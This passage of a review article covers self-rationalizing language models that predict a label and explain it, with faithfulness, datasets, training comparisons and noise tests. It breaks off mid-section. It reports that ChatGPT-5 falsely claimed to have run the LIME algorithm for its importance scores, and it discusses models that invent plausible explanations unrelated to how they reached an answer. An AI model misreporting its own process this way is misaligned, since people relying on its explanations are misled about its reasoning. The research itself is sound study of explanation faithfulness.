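# Self-rationalizing models: predicting a label and explaining it in one model, and what is known about their internals

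## How one model predicts a label and writes an explanation

A self-rationalizing model is a single language model that outputs both a label for a text and an explanation of that label in its own words. Given a film review, it might output "negative" and add that the acting was terrible. Researchers also call it a joint model, to distinguish it from a pipeline, in which one model writes an explanation and a second, separately trained model predicts the label from it. A joint model needs no special architecture and has half as many parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) as a pipeline built from two models of its size. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, called joint models the most common approach to free-text explanation and wrote that "little is understood about model internals". Nothing in how researchers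 build or train these models guarantees that the explanation describes how the model arrived at the label.

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets of human explanations and found three main kinds: highlights, which mark words of the input; structured explanations, which follow a prescribed form; and free text. Highlights are the simplest to check, and they are enough for some tasks. In the film review, marking the phrase "the acting was terrible" gives the reader most of the reason for the label. Much of the early research on joint models used two other tasks, where highlights explain less.

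### Two tasks where highlighting falls short

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis ("entailment"), rules it out ("contradiction"), or does neither ("neutral"). The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) contains 570,000 English sentence pairs. According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), the premises are image captions, and crowd workers wrote a hypothesis for each label. For *e-SNLI* (2018), Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues had crowd workers explain the labels. In one example, the premise describes a child in a swing with a woman standing behind her, and the hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing." The label is neutral, and the explanation is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

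A system that can only highlight words cannot explain how they relate. It might mark "child" and "woman" in the premise and "daughter" and "mother" in the hypothesis, which would satisfy a reader who already sees the problem. But a system that assumed the woman was the mother could mark the same four words and predict "entailment".

Commonsense question answering relies less on the given text. In *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) built 12,247 multiple-choice questions from ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday concepts and the relations between them. Each worker saw one concept, such as "river", and three others with the same relation to it, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". For each of the three, the worker wrote a question that only that concept answers. Workers were told to avoid words that give the answer away, so choosing the right answer usually takes background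 knowledge. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected explanations for these questions in the CoS-E dataset. One question is "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?", with the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Neither the question nor the choices contain that knowledge, so selecting words from them can't supply it.

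The workers who wrote the explanations in e-SNLI and CoS-E saw the correct label first. The e-SNLI workers had to highlight the words they thought essential and then write a sentence using at least half of them. The CoS-E workers explained why the given answer was the most appropriate one. A model trained on these explanations learns to write good justifications for a label that somebody else has supplied. The data contain no record of how any person or model reached the label.

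CoS-E is also much noisier than e-SNLI. For e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues sent template-like explanations (11% of the total) back for rewriting and estimated a remaining error rate of just under 10%. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) cite a CoS-E question with the answer "cooties" whose human explanation is "american horror comedy film directed". When they showed raters 100 human explanations from each dataset, a majority accepted 78 from e-SNLI and only 16 from CoS-E. Results on CoS-E therefore deserve more caution, especially when a model's explanations are scored by how closely they resemble the human ones.

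### Tokens, hidden states and output probabilities

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer gathers information for each token from other tokens (the attention step) and updates the token's vector. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) writes a model as a chain x → h → y from input to hidden states to output, where h(ℓ, t) is the hidden state at layer ℓ and token position t.

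The last layer gives each token in the vocabulary an estimated probability of coming next. The program running the model picks one token, often the most probable, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the model outputs an end marker.

Much of the early work on self-rationalizing models used T5, a Google model with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the input, and each token's hidden state can depend on every other input token. The decoder generates the output one token at a time, using the encoder's hidden states and the tokens generated so far. Most chat models today have only a decoder. They process the prompt and reply as one sequence, in which each hidden state can depend only on tokens at or before its own position.

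### From a purpose-built network to a prompt

Camburu and colleagues built their 2018 model, e-InferSent, by adding an explanation writer to an existing classifier. It is not a transformer. It works as follows:

1. An encoder reads the premise and the hypothesis separately and compresses each into a vector of 4,096 numbers, u and v. The encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of network that goes through a sentence word by word, in both directions, while carrying a running memory.
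2. The model combines the two into one feature vector, f = (u, v, |u − v|, u ⊙ v). The last two parts hold the difference and the product of u and v, number by number.
3. A small classifier turns f into probabilities for the three labels.
4. A decoder, also an LSTM, writes the explanation. It starts from f, receives f again at every word, and gets the label as its first word.

Training adjusts the network so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs fall from the targets. For e-InferSent it has two parts:

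L_total = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation

Each part is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct output, so it approaches zero as that probability approaches one. The explanation's part adds up over all its words and would be much larger than the label's without the weight α, which is between 0 and 1. Camburu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.6 based on label accuracy alone. The model labelled 80 of the first 100 test examples correctly, and a manual check scored about 35% of the explanations for those 80 as correct.

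In this design and some later ones, the decoder receives the correct label as its first word during training but the classifier's prediction at test time, so the model is never trained to explain an incorrect prediction. *Reason2Decide* (2025), which describes a T5-based model for clinical notes and biomedical questions, treats this mismatch, usually called exposure bias, as a defect. It gradually replaces the correct labels with the model's own predictions during training.

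Narang and colleagues removed the separate classifier by using T5, which treats every task as text in and text out and so generates the label as text. Their method, WT5, puts the word "explain" before the input and trains the model to write the label, then "explanation:" and the human explanation. For the film review, the input starts with "explain sentiment:" and the target is "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Without the word "explain", the target is only the label, so one model can learn from a mixture of explained and unexplained examples. WT5 uses the standard T5 loss, without α. Explanations are usually much longer than labels, so most of the tokens in that loss come from the explanation.

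Models can learn to do this from few example explanations. Narang and colleagues kept all of e-SNLI's labels but only 100 of its explanations, and their largest model, with 11 billion parameters, still wrote explanations closer to the human ones than the best previous system's were. Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, used only 48 training examples per task and had the model write the label, the word "because", and the explanation. They also tested GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model. Human judges rated how well its explanations justified the answer, giving them an average of 51 out of 100, compared with 76 for human-written ones.

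Current models do the same thing without any training on the task. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, instructed three open chat models of seven or eight billion parameters to answer a question about a passage and then justify the answer concisely from the passage. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asked for the explanation in a separate turn. The model first answers a multiple-choice question, and a second prompt then asks why it chose that option and ends with the word "Because". Larger commercial models also do this. In an example from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), GPT-5.2 responds to a moral dilemma by choosing to continue straight ahead, and explains the choice by a principle of not taking active measures.

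WT5 learned to explain its answers from a known set of human-written explanations for the same task. Prompted chat models learned to explain from general training on a vast range of text, and nobody can identify the examples that taught them to explain this kind of answer. Findings about one kind of model may therefore not apply to the other.

### What the order of the outputs implies

In e-InferSent, in WT5 and in the answer-then-explain prompts, the label comes first. The probability of the whole output then splits into two factors:

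p(label, explanation | input) = p(label | input) · p(explanation | input, label)

This factorization follows from the chain rule of probability, which holds for any pair of outputs in either order. It is informative here because it matches the order in which the model generates its output. The model first computes the left factor and produces a label. It then computes the right factor as it generates the explanation word by word, with each word depending on the input, the label and the words before it.

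When the model writes the label first, the explanation therefore cannot have caused the label. The label would be the same if the model stopped before writing the explanation. An explanation that begins with "because" can at best describe something that has already happened.

When a model writes its explanation after the label, the words of that explanation cannot affect the label, but explaining can still affect labels in two other ways. First, the explanation loss in training changes weights that the label also depends on, so a model that has learned to explain may label differently from one that has not. Second, the request for an explanation is part of the input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which asking for explanations changed how accurately models answered.

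Three things could connect a label with its explanation: the weights that both outputs share, the hidden states of the input that both can draw on, and the label token itself, which the model reads back as it begins to explain. How much information passes through the hidden states depends on the architecture. In e-InferSent, the explanation decoder receives f and the label word, but not the classifier's computations between them. In a transformer the connection can be richer, because attention gives the explanation's tokens access to hidden states at earlier positions, including the position from which the model predicted the label. This holds even when the request for an explanation comes in a later turn. A decoder-only model that processes the same conversation again computes the same hidden states for the question, because later text doesn't affect them. But Eftekharizadeh stresses that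 nothing guarantees that the explaining pass uses the representation that led to the answer.

Explanation-first order reverses the factors:

p(explanation, label | input) = p(explanation | input) · p(label | input, explanation)

Here the explanation is part of the model's input when it produces the label, so the explanation can affect the label. Rajani and colleagues trained explanation writers in both orders, calling explanation-first "reasoning" and label-first "rationalization". The two training formats are nearly identical, except that the text before the explanation ends with "commonsense says" for reasoning and with the answer and the word "because" for rationalization. The best-known later method that uses the explanation-first order is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out steps before its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*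 (Sun, 2026) gives chain-of-thought prompting the same factorization as older explain-then-predict systems.

An explanation written before the label can affect the label, but it may not. Wiegreffe and colleagues observe that a model asked to explain before it answers must in some sense settle on an answer in order to know what to explain. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports this in the models it examines, where a simple linear readout of the hidden states reveals the final answer before the written reasoning begins. Putting the explanation first therefore removes one obstacle to a faithful explanation but does not guarantee one.

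Some joint models use neither order. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, trained a single T5 to do both jobs, with a word at the front of the input that specifies whether to predict the label or write the explanation. In one version, the model receives the label as well as the task input when it writes the explanation. In another, it receives only the task input, so neither output is conditioned on the other, and only the shared input and weights connect them.

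### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of plausibility without any assurance of faithfulness is a text generator trained on human explanations, which is close to a description of e-InferSent. They also describe a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because its persuasiveness hides the error.

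Three of their recommendations apply to the experiments on joint models. People cannot judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because they would need to know how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation. Human ratings, such as those for GPT-3 above, therefore measure plausibility. Evaluations also should not depend on correct labels, since faithful explanations are as possible and as desirable for wrong predictions as for right ones. Finally, faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out and would not meet a strict yes-or-no standard.

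Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against taking a model's design as proof that its explanations are faithful. Marasović and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the explanations of self-rationalizing models are "arguably more faithful" than explanations added afterwards, because they are intrinsic to the model. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, that is a hypothesis to test. The loose tie between explanation and label in Hase and colleagues' input-only version suggests why, since an explanation can come from the same weights as the label and still have very little to do with it.

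### Three accounts of where the explanation comes from

There are broadly three possibilities for what happens inside a label-first model, and the swing example can illustrate each.

On the *shared computation* account, the model generates the explanation from the same internal states that produced the label. Its hidden states represent that the child need not be the woman's daughter. The model uses this representation to predict "neutral" and expresses it in the explanation.

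On the *reconstruction* account, the model generates a justification from the input and the finished label, without using whatever led to that label. Given the two sentences and the label "neutral", it generates the kind of reason people give for neutral pairs.

On the *separate computation* account, largely separate parts of the network produce the label and the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues consider this a real possibility for large models, which have spare parameters. Such a model could learn to label well and imitate human explanations well without relying on shared information.

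These accounts can overlap. A model might reuse part of what produced the label and make up the rest, or it might work differently on different inputs. None of the accounts fully determines whether an explanation is faithful. A reconstructed explanation can be correct by luck, especially when there is only one sensible reason to give, and an explanation that draws on the right hidden states can still describe them badly.

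Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that anything like the shared account is true of prompted models. Following an earlier argument, they hold that a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction but has no information about that process, so real introspection is unlikely. This is a reasonable default assumption, but it does not follow from the architecture. The explanation's tokens can attend to the hidden states that produced the label, so some information about the process is available. Whether a given model has learned to use that information has to be tested.

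The training loss does not distinguish between the accounts, because it depends only on the probabilities of the target tokens. Two models that assign the same probabilities to "neutral" and to the words of the human explanation have the same loss, even if they compute those probabilities differently. They might differ, for example, in whether they use the premise to predict the label. Earlier work that Camburu and colleagues cite found that a network shown only the hypothesis gets 67% of SNLI labels right, because some words are clues to the label. "Nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, and "friends" and "old" mostly in neutral pairs. Camburu and colleagues then tested whether a network could also produce correct explanations from the hypothesis alone. One network shown only the hypothesis got 66 of 100 labels right, while another produced correct explanations for only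 about 7.

So a model can predict many of the labels with a shortcut that is mostly useless for writing the explanations. A joint model could use the shortcut to predict "neutral" and properly compare the sentences only when writing about daughters and mothers. Its loss on that example could be as low as that of a model that compared the sentences from the start. It seems plausible that shared weights push training somewhat towards shared computation, since features learned for one output are available to the other, but the loss has no term that encourages this.

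Narang and colleagues wrote that their own approach improves interpretability only at the surface, and that "the model could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation" instead of accurately describing what caused its decision. They compared the model to humans in this respect.

Eftekharizadeh explains why reading more explanations will not settle which account is true. Suppose a researcher adds to the prompt a sentence that is known to change the model's answer, and the explanation doesn't mention it. The computation that produced the explanation may not have used the sentence, as the reconstruction account holds, or it may have used the sentence without mentioning it. The transcript looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the computation itself to tell them apart.

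## Training comparisons: one joint model against separate models

In the earliest experiments on joint models, researchers trained a joint model and an alternative on the same data, then compared only the labels and explanations they produced. Such comparisons can show whether a joint model is as efficient and accurate as its supporters claim, and how much information about the label its explanations contain. They can't show how the model formed an explanation, because a model that draws on the internal states that produced its label could score the same as one that makes up a reason afterwards. Most of the evidence here comes from models that researchers trained for these comparisons, using LSTMs in 2018 and fine-tuned language models after that. The exceptions are GPT-3 and three later chat models, which researchers only prompted.

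### What an explanation costs in accuracy

Camburu and colleagues trained their SNLI classifier five times with the explanation decoder and five times without it. Average test accuracy was 83.96% with the decoder and 84.01% without it, a gap much smaller than the spread between runs. When the model with the decoder labelled an example correctly, its explanation was correct only 34.68% of the time.

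They also built an explanation-first pipeline, whose label predictor received only the explanation. Accuracy fell to 81.71%, while the share of correct explanations rose to 64.27%. Generating the explanation first can account for only part of this improvement, because the pipeline differed from the joint model in other ways. Its explanation generator had an attention mechanism, which the joint model lacked, and without it the share was 49.8%. The researchers also chose the joint model's settings by label accuracy and the pipeline's by how well it predicted human explanations.

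Camburu and colleagues argued that when the pipeline predicts a correct label, there is more reason to trust that it did so for the right reasons. Their hypothesis-only test gives this some support, since word clues were enough to get 66 of 100 labels right but only 6.83 explanations (the graders gave partial credit). Such clues are therefore less useful to a system that must produce a correct explanation before the label than to a joint model that predicts the label first.

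WT5 removed most of the trade-off between accuracy and good explanations, at least on e-SNLI. Narang and colleagues did not change T5's loss or training procedure, which is the main basis for the claim that joint models are easy to use. Their 11-billion-parameter version reached 92.3% accuracy on e-SNLI, up from a previous best of 91.6%, and 82.7% on CoS-E, a point below the previous best. Raters accepted 90 of 100 model explanations on e-SNLI and 30 of 100 on CoS-E, compared with 78 and 16 for the human explanations in the datasets.

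That doesn't make WT5 better than people at explaining. The researchers' own explanations for some CoS-E questions scored 0.51 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the dataset's explanations, while WT5 scored 5.17. Narang and colleagues concluded that WT5 had probably learned quirks of the dataset. The raters judged only whether an explanation supported the predicted label, which is a test of plausibility.

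The closest comparison between joint models and pipelines comes from Wiegreffe and colleagues, who used T5-Base, a version with 220 million parameters. For each dataset they fine-tuned five copies, which differed only in what they received and what they had to produce:

- input → label
- input → label and explanation (the joint model)
- input → explanation
- explanation → label
- input and explanation → label

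The third and fourth copies together form a pipeline with 440 million parameters. The table shows the percentage of labels that each arrangement predicted correctly. CoS-E has two versions, v1.0 with three answer choices per question and the noisier v1.11 with five.

| How the label was obtained | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the input, by a label-only model | 90.95 | 69.16 | 61.75 |
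| From the input, by the joint model | 90.81 | 64.84 | 55.61 |
| From the joint model's explanation alone | 90.52 | 62.00 | 53.15 |
| From the pipeline's explanation alone | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |
| From a human explanation alone | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |
| From the input and a human explanation | 98.72 | 90.42 | 80.84 |

The joint model had half as many parameters as the pipeline but beat it on every dataset. Compared with the label-only model, its accuracy was 0.14 points lower on e-SNLI, or about 14 of 9,824 test examples, and 4.32 and 6.14 points lower on the two versions of CoS-E. The larger drops on CoS-E could be due to its size, since it has fewer than 10,000 training examples against about 549,000 in e-SNLI, or to the poor quality of many of its explanations.

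The pipeline's accuracy is low partly because it explains before it predicts. If the label-only model predicted first and a second model then explained its label, the system would also have 440 million parameters, but its accuracy would equal the label-only model's, which is higher than the joint model's on all three datasets. This system would lose the pipeline's main attraction, that the explanation determines the label, but the joint model lacks that too. The joint model's clear advantage over such a system is that it is smaller.

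### Information about the label in the explanation

The third and fourth rows of the table show results from testing the explanations themselves. A model trained to predict labels from human explanations received generated ones instead. On CoS-E v1.0, it predicted the correct answer from 62.00% of the joint model's explanations and 53.47% of the pipeline's. On e-SNLI the gap was much smaller, 90.52% against 89.11%. Wiegreffe and colleagues take this as evidence that a model needs to learn from labels to write good explanations. The pipeline's explanation generator was trained without labels, so it had to infer what it was supposed to explain.

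However, the joint model has a simpler advantage, which is that it writes its answer first and can repeat it in the explanation. For the hamburger question, it answered "have fun" and explained that "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do". This explanation reveals the answer but gives no reason for it, a problem known as label leakage. The table is consistent with a lot of leakage, since labels recovered from the joint model's explanations were nearly as accurate as the model's own labels, with gaps of 0.3 to 2.8 points, and explanations that only restated the label would produce the same pattern.

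This may also explain why the two e-SNLI comparisons disagree. In 2018, Camburu and colleagues found that the pipeline wrote better explanations, while in the 2021 T5 experiment the joint model did. But the 2018 study graded by hand whether the argument was correct, whereas the 2021 experiment measured whether the explanation pointed to the correct label. The underlying models were also very different.

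The last two rows of the table concern sufficiency, the assumption that the explanation alone contains enough information to determine the label. Explanation-first pipelines depend on it because their second model predicts the label without the input. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested it with human explanations, so that poor model-written explanations could not cause a failure. On CoS-E v1.11, accuracy was 68.63% from the explanation alone and 80.84% with the question added. Adding the question raised accuracy by 5.58 points on v1.0, and adding the input raised it by only 1.05 points on e-SNLI, probably because e-SNLI's workers were told to write self-contained explanations.

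Even there, an explanation can fail to determine the label. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person", which correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". People normally explain things to someone who already knows the question, and they leave out what that person knows. These omissions are a disadvantage for a pipeline, which must predict the label from the explanation alone. A joint model doesn't have this problem, so it is a more natural fit for such tasks, but its explanation can also drift away from the label because it doesn't have to determine it.

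### A quality score that falls below zero

Wiegreffe and colleagues also wanted to measure what an explanation adds to the input. They defined its quality as a difference between two accuracies:

quality = acc(input + explanation → label) − acc(input → label)

On CoS-E v1.0, the label-only model scored 69.16%, and the model that also received a human explanation scored 90.42%, so human explanations have a quality of +21.26. With the joint model's explanations the result was −6.21, and with the pipeline's it was −12.11. The other datasets show the same order:

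| Source of explanations | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | +7.77 | +21.26 | +19.09 |
| Joint model | −0.86 | −6.21 | −6.06 |
| Pipeline | −1.63 | −12.11 | −12.77 |

An explanation can be worse than none, even though the predictor still has the whole question. Both accuracies measure agreement with the *correct* label, but a generated explanation supports whatever label the model that wrote it chose. The joint model answers about 35% of the CoS-E v1.0 questions wrongly. If it wrongly picks "indigestion", its explanation pulls the predictor towards that answer too. The predictor is easily misled because it learned from human explanations, which were written for the correct answer.

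A negative score is therefore not evidence of unfaithfulness. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer would lower the score as much as an invented one. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't separate poor explanations from poor labels. This also affects their comparison of the joint model with the pipeline, because the joint model labels more accurately. They measured agreement with the correct label, rather than with the model's own label as they normally would have, because they planned to use the score on models disrupted by noise, whose outputs often contain no usable label.

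### How learning to explain changes the labels

Training a model on explanations can affect the labels it predicts through the shared weights, even though an explanation written after the label can't affect that label. Camburu and colleagues found early evidence of this when they reused their sentence encoder, without further training, for ten other language tasks. The encoder trained with explanations did significantly better than one trained only on labels on four tasks and worse on one. As a control, they trained a third encoder whose decoder had to reproduce the two input sentences instead of explaining the label. That encoder did worse than the label-only one on six tasks and better on two. Something in the explanations evidently helped, since just generating text did more harm than good.

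Learning to write human explanations might steer a model away from shortcuts, because the explanations describe the reasons people consider relevant. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested this in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in a dataset without being a reason for it, like the word clues in SNLI. They fine-tuned six models from the T5, BART and GPT-2 families, with 140 to 774 million parameters, either on labels alone or on labels followed by explanations. They then tested the models on examples where the shortcuts fail, such as SNLI pairs whose words were associated with the wrong label.

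The effect of explanations depended on the amount of training data. With 1,000 examples, explanations raised BART-Base's accuracy on this hard set by 1.4 points. With 10,000, they lowered it by 4.5 points, and accuracy was still lower with 100,000. Most of the other models broadly followed this pattern on natural language inference, gaining when data were scarce and sometimes losing when data were plentiful, but BART-Large did not get worse. The larger model in each family generally did better. Results on commonsense questions were more mixed.

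The content of the explanations also mattered. Ross and colleagues shuffled the explanations among 1,000 training examples, so that each came with another example's explanation. For BART-Large, real explanations improved accuracy on the hard set by about 2 points, while shuffled ones reduced it by about 2.5. On commonsense questions, explanations of why the right answer is right improved overall accuracy by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other answers are wrong reduced it by 4.1.

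Ross and colleagues trained T5-Base on ECQA, a more careful set of explanations for CommonsenseQA, and gave the model each training example twice, once with its explanation and once with only the label. The model gained 3.4 points from explanations with 1,000 examples and showed no clear change with the full 7,598. T5-Base's drop in accuracy on CoS-E is therefore probably not inherent to joint training. It could come from noisy explanations, or from a training loss in which the explanation's many tokens outweigh the label.

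These results show that label and explanation are not wholly separate inside these models, because training on one changes the other. They fall far short of showing that an explanation reports the reasons for a label. A model could learn better features from explanations and then not use them when it explains a particular case. Where explanation training made models rely more on shortcuts, the people who wrote the training explanations had not cited those shortcuts as reasons.

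### Few examples and unfamiliar data

Human explanations are expensive to collect, so joint models are more practical if they need few of them. Narang and colleagues cut the number of explanations for CoS-E to 100 while keeping all the labels, and neither WT5's accuracy nor the quality of its explanations changed noticeably. WT5 needed more explanations when they had to mark passages of the input. On film reviews, its explanation score fell to nearly zero as the number of training explanations was reduced toward 100.

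WT5 could also explain labels on a dataset that had no explanations. Narang and colleagues trained it on e-SNLI with explanations and on MNLI, a more varied inference dataset, with labels only. Its label accuracy on MNLI was 91.5%, and raters accepted 82% of its explanations. When the same method was used to transfer from one set of film reviews to another, raters accepted 94%. Transfer from inference to commonsense questions was harder. The researchers had to give both tasks a similar format, and even then the model did not always produce an explanation. The 2018 joint model, which was not trained on MNLI, produced correct explanations for only 1.92% of the MNLI examples it labelled correctly.

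This flexibility is useful, but it is consistent with more than one account of where the explanations come from. WT5 may have learned to describe what its hidden states represent about an example, a skill that would transfer to any label it can predict. Or it may have learned to justify a given label for a given pair of sentences, which would transfer equally well.

Marasović and colleagues also used few labels. Their benchmark, FEB, has four tasks with 48 training examples each, and they repeated every experiment on 60 different samples of the data. Three raters scored each explanation on a four-step scale from "no" (0) to "yes" (100), but only for examples that the model had answered correctly. The averages, 51 for GPT-3 and 76 for humans, are mean ratings, not percentages of acceptable explanations. One task, deciding whether a post is offensive, slightly raises GPT-3's average because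 for harmless posts the model only has to write "This post does not imply anything offensive", which earned about 93. GPT-3 scored 53 on offensive posts and between 42 and 45 on the other three tasks.

Within the T5-based models, larger versions produced both better labels and better explanations. Across model families, more accurate labels did not always come with better explanations. On a task that asks which of two sentences makes less sense, a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters was right 89% of the time, and its explanations scored 33. GPT-3, which saw the examples only in its prompt, was right 74% of the time, but its explanations scored 42. Doing a task well and justifying the answers well are evidently partly different skills.

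Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test on unfamiliar data in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*. They fine-tuned about 700 versions of T5-Large and OLMo-7B, an open decoder-only model, each on one of two datasets with explanations. They then tested them on 19 other datasets covering inference, fact-checking, and the detection of false statements in machine-written summaries. Training on a few examples again worked about as well as training on many. T5-Large's explanations received an average human rating of 0.679 out of 1 after training on 64 well-chosen e-SNLI examples per label, and 0.678 after training on the whole dataset. More data could also make explanations worse. After training on all of e-SNLI, OLMo's explanations received the lowest rating of any model rated (0.408), perhaps because it had lost some of its earlier abilities.

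Yang and colleagues scored explanations on all 19 datasets with a model trained to predict whether people would find them acceptable. Explanations from their most accurate version of OLMo averaged 36.6 on inference, 27.6 on fact-checking and 22.1 on summaries, where the texts are much longer. OLMo's label scores rose over the same three groups, from 61.0 to 64.2 and 66.8, so labelling clearly held up better than explaining. The rise itself means little, because all the summary datasets have only two labels to choose from and many of the others have three.

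Yang and colleagues also report that models that predict labels more accurately tend to write better explanations. This correlation may hint that prediction and explanation share something, but some of it is built into the measure, because the automatic scorer always received the correct label and was therefore likely to give a low score to any explanation of a wrong prediction. The same problem made the T5 quality scores negative.

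### Cheap explanations from prompted models

For a prompted chat model, there is no second model to train, and the saving is in computation. Instead of asking the model for an explanation, researchers can work one out by changing parts of the input and observing when the answer changes. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1-8B in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing, such as whether a "Nikon D850" and a "Nikon D750" are the same camera.

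Along with its answer, each model gave a score for how much every part of the records had mattered and an edited pair of records that should reverse the answer. The results are hard to transfer to free-text explanations, but both the scores and the edits can be checked. To check the scores, Teofili and colleagues removed the parts scored as most important first and measured how quickly the model's performance fell, using the area under the performance curve, where lower is better. To check the edits, they submitted the edited records to the model and counted how often the answer changed.

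The models' own scores for whole fields of a record gave areas between 0.15 and 0.32, while the perturbation methods stayed below 0.1. The models' own field-level edits reversed the answer in 63% to 81% of cases, compared with 82% to 100% for edits found by experiment or by a hybrid method. Self-explanations took by far the least computation because they came with the prediction in a single call, whereas perturbation methods need many calls for each explanation. The hybrid used the model's own explanations to choose which parts of the records to test, and it came close to the quality of the full perturbation methods with as little as a tenth of the computation.

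The comparison somewhat favours the perturbation methods because they search for influential changes, and the test consists of making such changes. Still, someone who asks what would have reversed a decision wants an edit that reverses it, and the models often failed to supply one. They were no more reliable in explaining how they had produced the scores. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, a perturbation algorithm that requires repeated queries to a model, but none of the three models had run such an algorithm. In several other responses, it described its numbers as "illustrative placeholders".

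## Noise and attribution tests of the link between label and explanation

Training comparisons do not show whether a joint model's label and explanation depend on anything in common inside the model. Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two tests of this for their fine-tuned T5-Base models. They reasoned that if the mechanisms behind the two outputs are closely linked, both outputs should break down under similar amounts of noise (*robustness equivalence*) and depend on the same input words (*feature importance agreement*). They claim only that these properties are necessary for faithfulness, so a model that has both may still give unfaithful explanations.

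### Adding noise until the output breaks down

T5 converts each input token into an embedding, the vector that enters its first layer. Wiegreffe and colleagues added Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ² to these embeddings. They added the noise only when running the trained models.

At any noise level, the label and the explanation can each be stable or unstable, which gives four possible outcomes:

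| | Explanation stable | Explanation unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Label stable** | Consistent with a strong link | Evidence against a strong link |
| **Label unstable** | Evidence against a strong link | Consistent with a strong link |

To measure the stability of labels, the researchers counted how many changed and tracked accuracy. For explanations they used the quality score from their training comparisons. The hamburger question shows what happened to a single output as the noise increased:

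| σ² | Label | Rest of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | have fun | A statement that people are only trying to have fun |
| 5 | have fun | The same explanation |
| 10 | have fun | "eating a hamburger with friends is fun" |
| 15 | have fun | Nearly the first explanation again, with a mention of eating a hamburger with friends |
| 20 | None | Fragments of the question, then "a hamburger is a hamburger" |
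| 25 | None | "is the only thing that is", then a row of quotation marks |
| 30 | None | "a indigestion:" over and over |
| 35 | None | The letter "a" and a row of quotation marks |

In this example, the wording of the explanation varied up to a noise level of 15 but still supported the label. At 20, both the label and the supporting explanation were lost. The pattern was the same across CoS-E v1.0, where label accuracy fell most steeply between 15 and 20 and explanation quality was lowest at 20. On CoS-E v1.11, most labels changed between 10 and 20, and explanation quality was again lowest at 20. On e-SNLI, most labels changed between 15 and 30. Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that label and explanation were strongly associated on all three datasets.

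As noise increases, explanation quality falls to a minimum and then rises back towards zero, probably because the model that predicts labels from the explanations starts to ignore them. At σ² = 30, the repeated "indigestion" still suggests a wrong answer, but the quotation marks at σ² = 35 suggest no answer. The researchers therefore counted explanations as unstable at every noise level beyond the minimum, even where the score had recovered.

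Other outputs suggest that a shared breakdown is weaker evidence of a link between label and explanation. One question asks what a computer might cause for someone who uses it to talk to their granddaughter. The model wrongly answers "stress" and explains that "a computer is used to communicate with a granddaughter", which gives no reason for stress. The label and explanation both stay almost unchanged up to a noise level of 15, then break down together. The example therefore fits robustness equivalence even though the explanation has little to do with the label.

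In another example, the question is what to do when communicating with one's boss. At noise levels 20 and 25, the output still begins with the correct answer, "transfer of information", but lacks the word "explanation", which normally separates the label from the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues counted a label as wrong whenever this separator was missing, so under heavy noise accuracy fell to zero rather than to chance. Part of the measured drop therefore comes from a broken output format, which the label and explanation share regardless of how the model produces each one.

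### Whether the same words matter to both outputs

The other test uses gradients to estimate how much each input token matters. Before a model turns its scores for possible next tokens into probabilities, each score is called a logit. The gradient of a logit with respect to an input embedding measures how much the logit would respond to a tiny change in that embedding. It has as many components as the embedding, and Wiegreffe and colleagues added up their absolute values to get a single score:

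a(xᵢ, l) = ‖∂l / ∂xᵢ‖₁

Here xᵢ is the embedding of input token i and l is the logit of one output token. Because the output contains several tokens, they summed the scores over all of them. That sum splits into a part for the label and a part for the explanation:

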